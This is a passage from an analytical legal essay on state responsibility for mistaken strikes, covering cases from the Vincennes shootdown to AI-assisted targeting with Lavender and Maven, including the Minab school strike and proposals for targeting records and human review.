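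Reagan also said that American forces had acted in self-defence against Iranian gunboats. If the gunboats had attacked unlawfully, the United States was already defending itself when the crew made their mistake, so the main question is whether the crew chose the target with proper care. If the gunboats had not attacked unlawfully, the claim of self-defence depends entirely on the supposed F-14. The Ninth Circuit noted that some sources accused the Navy of provoking the fight, and that the Justice Department's own briefs to the International Court of Justice placed the Vincennes in Iranian waters. The court did not have to resolve the dispute, because the exception applied either way.

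McCarthy recounts that on 20 July 1988 the United Nations Security Council unanimously expressed deep distress but assigned no blame and ordered no compensation. Reagan had offered the victims' families money *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and not because the law required it. The dead came from six countries, and every government except Iran's accepted the offer. Iran wanted the United States to admit that the attack was wrongful and that it owed reparations.

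That demand concerned wrongdoing as well as money. A state that pays *ex gratia* can maintain that its act was justified and that the dead were victims of misfortune. If it pays because it owes compensation, it concedes that it wronged them, even if it has an excuse. States have taken both positions after shooting down airliners, and some have refused to pay at all. According to McCarthy, the Soviet Union rejected every claim after its fighters attacked an Air France aircraft in 1952, whereas China accepted responsibility for shooting down a Cathay Pacific airliner two years later.

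Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. The Court can hear a case only if both states have consented, so Iran relied on clauses in three treaties that both had signed: the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft and their 1955 treaty of amity. The United States objected that none of them covered the dispute. In 1991, McCarthy expected the Court to accept jurisdiction under the treaty of amity and then find that the Vincennes had acted in self-defence. He recommended that an international body such as the International Civil Aviation Organization set up a compulsory system for compensating victims.

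The judges never ruled on either point, because the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each other victim. The money was part of a $131.8 million settlement that also resolved unrelated claims. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit liability, and it again paid *ex gratia*, on terms Iran had rejected in 1988.

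### Whether a mistake can excuse a state

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". No aircraft was attacking the Vincennes. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can still claim self-defence when it honestly or reasonably believed it was under attack.

On the strictest view, even a reasonable mistake cannot excuse a state that uses force in self-defence. The UN Charter requires an actual attack, and a state that has attacked nobody should not have to bear the loss caused by another's error. The state that fired also usually holds most of the evidence about what its forces believed. Holding it responsible need not be harsh, since a state cannot go to prison and its soldiers may be blameless. The International Court of Justice came close to this view in 2003, when it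 ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms during the Iran-Iraq War. It held that whether force is necessary for self-defence is an objective question that leaves a state no discretion. But the United States had not pleaded a reasonable mistake, so the ruling does not quite settle whether one would excuse a state.

The case for excusing reasonable mistakes is that a state must often act before it can be certain. If it commits a wrong whenever it acts on false information, it may have to let a missile hit before it can safely respond. McCarthy must have had something like this in mind, since he expected the Vincennes's claim of self-defence to succeed even though there was no F-14. Excusing every honest mistake is much harder to defend, because a state could then benefit from having poor intelligence or an unreliable classification system.

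If reasonableness is the test, the outcome depends on whose knowledge counts. A crew may reasonably trust a label while officials of the same state have test results showing that such labels are often wrong. It would be strange to call the state's mistake reasonable because nobody had told the crew. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in the Gibraltar case, accepting the soldiers' belief but holding the United Kingdom responsible for the planning. On this approach, the Patriot crew's good reasons would not clear their government unless it could also defend the breadth of the criteria.

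A compromise is to excuse the state but still make it pay compensation. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, left open whether a state with a valid defence owes compensation for material loss. Such compensation would resemble the *ex gratia* payments for Flight 655, except that the victims' families would be entitled to the money.

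### Fault and causation when AI is involved

The dispute about mistakes is over whether a state that has used force has a defence. With AI, it may be unclear whether the state used force in the legal sense. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether a breach of Article 2(4) requires intention and causation. Lawyers have paid little attention to either because both are usually obvious when a state fires a conventional weapon.

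He discusses "unintended engagements", in which an AI system acts in a way its developers and users did not intend. In one of his examples, a state sends a drone to kill a terrorist in another country, but faulty facial recognition leads it to kill a civilian. If this happens near a border, the drone might even kill someone in a third country. If Article 2(4) requires intention, the third country may have no claim that the state used force against it. If responsibility is objective, the drone's action is enough to support that claim, whatever the state intended.

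A decision-support system usually leaves less room for this argument, because a person intends to fire. The crew of the Vincennes meant to destroy an Iranian aircraft and did so. The United States therefore intended to use force against Iran on almost any definition, and its mistake mattered only to whether it had a defence. The Tornado case is closer to that of the drone near the border, because the Patriot crew meant to destroy an Iraqi missile but hit a British aircraft. A rule requiring an intention to use force against the state that suffers it would therefore not cover the shot.

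Buchan separates two easily confused questions about causation. The first is whether a state's conduct must have caused the harm for the state to have broken the rule. The second, which he sets aside, is how much of the resulting injury the state must repair after a breach.

A human decision to fire makes it simpler to show that a state's breach caused the deaths. A private supplier can argue that the operator's choice came between its software and the deaths, but the state cannot, because the operator, the officers who trained him and the official who approved the criteria all act for the state. The state can therefore have caused the deaths even if it is unclear which of them was most at fault.

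Buchan imagines someone who works out how a system recognises military objects and puts stickers on a civilian object so that the system attacks it. If an operator fired because an enemy had tricked the system in this way, the enemy's deception would also be a cause of the deaths. The state's own soldier would still have fired the missile, but the state could argue more strongly that the mistake was reasonable, provided it had tested the system for such tricks.

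The conduct of the victim's state matters when deciding reparation. The United States blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. Even if Iran was careless, that would not make an unlawful shot lawful, though a court might reduce the compensation. Iran could answer that the airliner was in its assigned airway and sending the correct code, and that an aircraft doing both should not need protection from a warship's mistakes.

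## Planned strikes on targets proposed by software

A crew that mistakes an airliner for a fighter can at least plead that it had no time. But a state may also claim self-defence for a whole campaign, in which officers choose targets days or weeks ahead from lists that software helped compile. Even if the state's claim is valid, the officer who approves one of these strikes is usually in no danger himself and has time to ask another question.

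His legal position also differs, because his state's claim of self-defence does not by itself clear him. He has to rely on the law of war, which lets him attack soldiers and military objects but not civilians. The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the rule binding on all states as customary law. More is feasible for an officer with a week, who can order new photographs, than for a Patriot crew with a minute, who could do little more than interrogate the track.

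### When checking becomes a duty

The earlier test of whether an operator may fire compared firing with holding fire. An officer planning a strike can also check the target first and attack later. Let *p* now be the probability that the target is what its label says, and *A* the number of innocent people who will die if it isn't. As before, *w* is the weight of killing compared with failing to save. Let *q* be the chance that a check would expose a false label, and *d* the number of people who will die because of the delay if the label is right. He should check first if

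*q* × *w* × (1 − *p*) × *A* > *p* × *d*.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a building labelled "naval base" is a school with 150 people inside, and that a check would expose such a mistake half the time. Even if killing weighs no more than failing to save (*w* = 1), the left side is 0.75, so he may skip the check only if he expects at least 0.75 deaths from the delay. If killing weighs five times as much, the threshold rises to 3.75 deaths. A building that has stood in one place for years will usually still be there tomorrow, so *d* is close to zero and he must check even if the chance of error is remote.

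Some planned strikes are urgent. A hypothetical case on the defence website War on the Rocks involves a commander responsible for scores of deaths who is about to leave a compound for an unknown destination. Waiting might lead to more deaths, though the officer deciding whether to strike is not in danger. Superiors can also create urgency by demanding many strikes at once. A reviewer who has only a minute for each target may have some of the battery operator's excuse, but the people who set that pace have to justify it.

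The person who launches the weapon may never see the software's output. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, interviewed in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes targeting systems as several algorithms, each feeding the next. A sailor who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates has even less reason to doubt them than the Patriot crew had to doubt their screen. The officer who approved the target is the counterpart of the Patriot battery operator, but usually lacks the operator's main excuse.

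### Lavender

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, describes a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Abraham's account relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. At its peak, the system had marked 37,000 people, according to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research site at Utrecht University.

According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. Another said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

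The Israeli military rejects this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the computer's data is only advisory and humans still make the key targeting decisions. The officers also describe a human approving each target, so the dispute is mainly about what that approval involved. Logs of how long each review lasted and what the reviewer opened could settle much of it.

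The Inquirer adds that +972 put Lavender's error rate at 10%. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors. If one in five of the people wrongly marked was a woman, the check would remove two of every 100 people marked, leaving 90 militants and eight men who were not militants. The error rate would fall from 10% to about 8%.

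More thorough review would have been slow but possible. At 20 minutes each, 37,000 reviews take about 12,300 hours, which 50 officers working eight hours a day could complete in about a month. A real militant may attack somebody during such a delay, but a mistaken strike can also kill people besides the target. An opinion article republished by Formosa Deportiva describes a second system, "Where's Daddy?", that tracked suspects to their homes, where bombs often killed their families as well.

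One soldier quoted in the same article trusted a statistical mechanism more than a comrade who had just lost a friend. That is reasonable, because grief and anger distort judgement. But people still chose how much evidence was enough to mark someone as a militant, and if they chose carelessly, a machine without emotions can still apply that threshold thousands of times.

If the officers' account is accurate, their share of the decision, by Douer and Meyer's measure, was close to zero. As with a battery operator, this does not settle how much they are to blame. An officer who knew that one label in ten was wrong, and had time to look further, can't say he was misled. But the army's sweeping approval reduces his fault, and much of the blame shifts to whoever decided he did not need to look.

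### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used computer vision to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines such detections with other intelligence. According to War on the Rocks, the system ran Anthropic's language model Claude during the 2026 war with Iran and helped generate and rank targets.

Maven's speed is better documented than how carefully people reviewed its output. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff using Maven did in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. War on the Rocks divides a day by 1,000 strikes to get about 86 seconds per decision, but nobody measured the actual time, and teams can work in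 parallel and review targets before a war starts. Brian Hudson, in an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) quotes unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described an accumulation of small errors. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September.

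The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, commercial satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by about 2017 and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

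Planners reportedly used images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field. Either the planners' image was older than reported and they needed a new one, or it did show the school and they only needed to examine it properly.

The false label came from a database that people maintained. A correct entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike, but it is much less clear that removing Maven would have. Without it, planners would have started from the same entry, which earlier human reviews had failed to correct. But they would have worked more slowly and perhaps chosen fewer targets, so they might have noticed the mistake or not targeted this building.

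The officials criticised how staff used AI. Some people at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it gave no warning. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an error of omission, a form of automation bias. If Maven had no function for detecting outdated entries, it would have shown no warning whether the target was a school or a barracks, so the lack of a warning was not evidence of which it was.

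Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. The people who deployed the system should have established beforehand whether it re-examined that intelligence, and told its users.

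Software might not have given a warning even with newer images. Vals AI, a research institute, showed current general-purpose models satellite images of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or rank military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of standard trials, though results differed widely between developers. The researchers did not test Maven itself.

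Early accounts of the strike conflicted. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but cites officials who blamed human error rather than new technology. Both could be true, since software can build a list from an entry that people failed to update. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with American strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and civilians who had been misidentified in 2021.

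The facts reported so far support her title. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had been cut, did not review the site. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His criticism applies especially to a fixed building, because checking it would have taken little effort. The officials also blamed the administration's order to open with an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets, so the responsibility extends above Central Command.

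A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. To convict an individual, prosecutors would need records to prove what he knew about the site when he approved the strike.

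### The records that a counterfactual test needs

An American strike in Iraq shows how an inquiry can fail for lack of records. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The military acknowledged that it had killed him unintentionally.

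*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, reports that journalists asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

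The second answer greatly weakens the first. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target, and investigators who never look for AI will find no indication of it. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, says the statement implies that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That is plausible, though the spokesperson may have meant only that nobody could match this strike to Moore's remarks. The label may also have been correct, if the car was a proper target and al-Rawi was a bystander.

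The table sets out what an inquiry would need for a counterfactual test, and how much of it is public for Minab.

| Record | Why the test needs it | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| The label and the data behind it | To work out what a correct label would have changed | The database listed a Revolutionary Guards facility. Accounts of the imagery are hard to reconcile. |
| When the label appeared, and to whom | To establish whether it came before the decision or merely confirmed it | Not public |
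| The alternatives, including other targets and available checks | To judge whether the approver could have discovered the error | The 2019 note was in a separate system. Whether anyone carried out vetting is unclear. |
| The approver's reasons | To find out whether the label or something else persuaded him | Officials say some staff over-relied on Maven, but no approver's reasons are public. |

The command also has to record the targets that officers refuse. If its files list 500 approved strikes and no refusals, nobody can tell whether officers approved every proposal or one in ten. An analyst then cannot calculate the human share of the decisions or estimate the probability of necessity.

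Hurried officers may paste the same reason into every file. Planned strikes allow a better method, which a battery could never use. A command could withhold the software's recommendation on a random sample of targets, record what the officer decides without it, and then show him the recommendation before anyone attacks. Random selection would remove the confounding that makes most combat data unreliable.

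The review of the mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed, and War on the Rocks argues that AI targeting systems must be open to the same kind of audit. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has already created a standard disclosure to put on intelligence products made with AI. The disclosure will help only if it stays attached as the intelligence moves towards the strike and does not get lost, as the word "suspect" did in Gibraltar within a few conversations.

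Secrecy can hide the software's role even when somebody knows it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven's part became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If her account is right, the detection was probably a but-for cause of the deaths. The detection was accurate, since there was a vehicle, so if Barakat told the truth, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat.

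### What the Somalia figures can establish

The military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars tried a cruder comparison. Manson dates Maven's arrival in Somalia to December 2017, so Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after it. Airwars compiles its record from sources that include official statements, local reporting and social media.

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that the number of alleged American strikes rose from 64 before Maven to 153 afterwards, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

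Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. With so few strikes, chance could explain the change from one strike in seven to one in five. The counts are also uncertain. For the whole campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 civilian deaths, while the US military confirms five.

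The study cannot separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, describes a lower threshold for attacking, a weaker standard of certainty about civilian casualties and approval at lower levels of command. Any of these could have increased strikes and deaths without new software. Comparing the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months after its arrival would help a little, though the numbers would be very small.

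Adjusting for the number of strikes would not solve the problem either. Maven was meant partly to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, which is a fair answer to anyone who says that it did. He does not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in deaths. The figures also cannot rule out that deaths would have risen even more without Maven.

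### Human review in the Geneva negotiations

In September 2026, 128 governments met in Geneva to approve a report that could become the basis of a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to an article republished by Formosa Deportiva, American and Russian lawyers weakened a provision that would have required humans to review targets developed by AI before a strike. The article, which argues for strict limits on such systems, quotes neither version of the provision, so readers cannot tell from it how much protection the change removed.

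The treaty may not cover Maven or Lavender. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the UN definition covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target, and that in November governments were still deciding whether to begin negotiations. A system is therefore outside the definition if a person approves its proposals, even if that person takes only 20 seconds and adds little to the decision.

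Broadening the definition of the weapon to include any software that contributes to the choice of a target would be a problem, because it would also cover the old database that listed the Minab school as a military site. A rule about how strikes are approved would be more useful. It could require the approver to see how old the intelligence is, have time to question it, and record why they accepted it.
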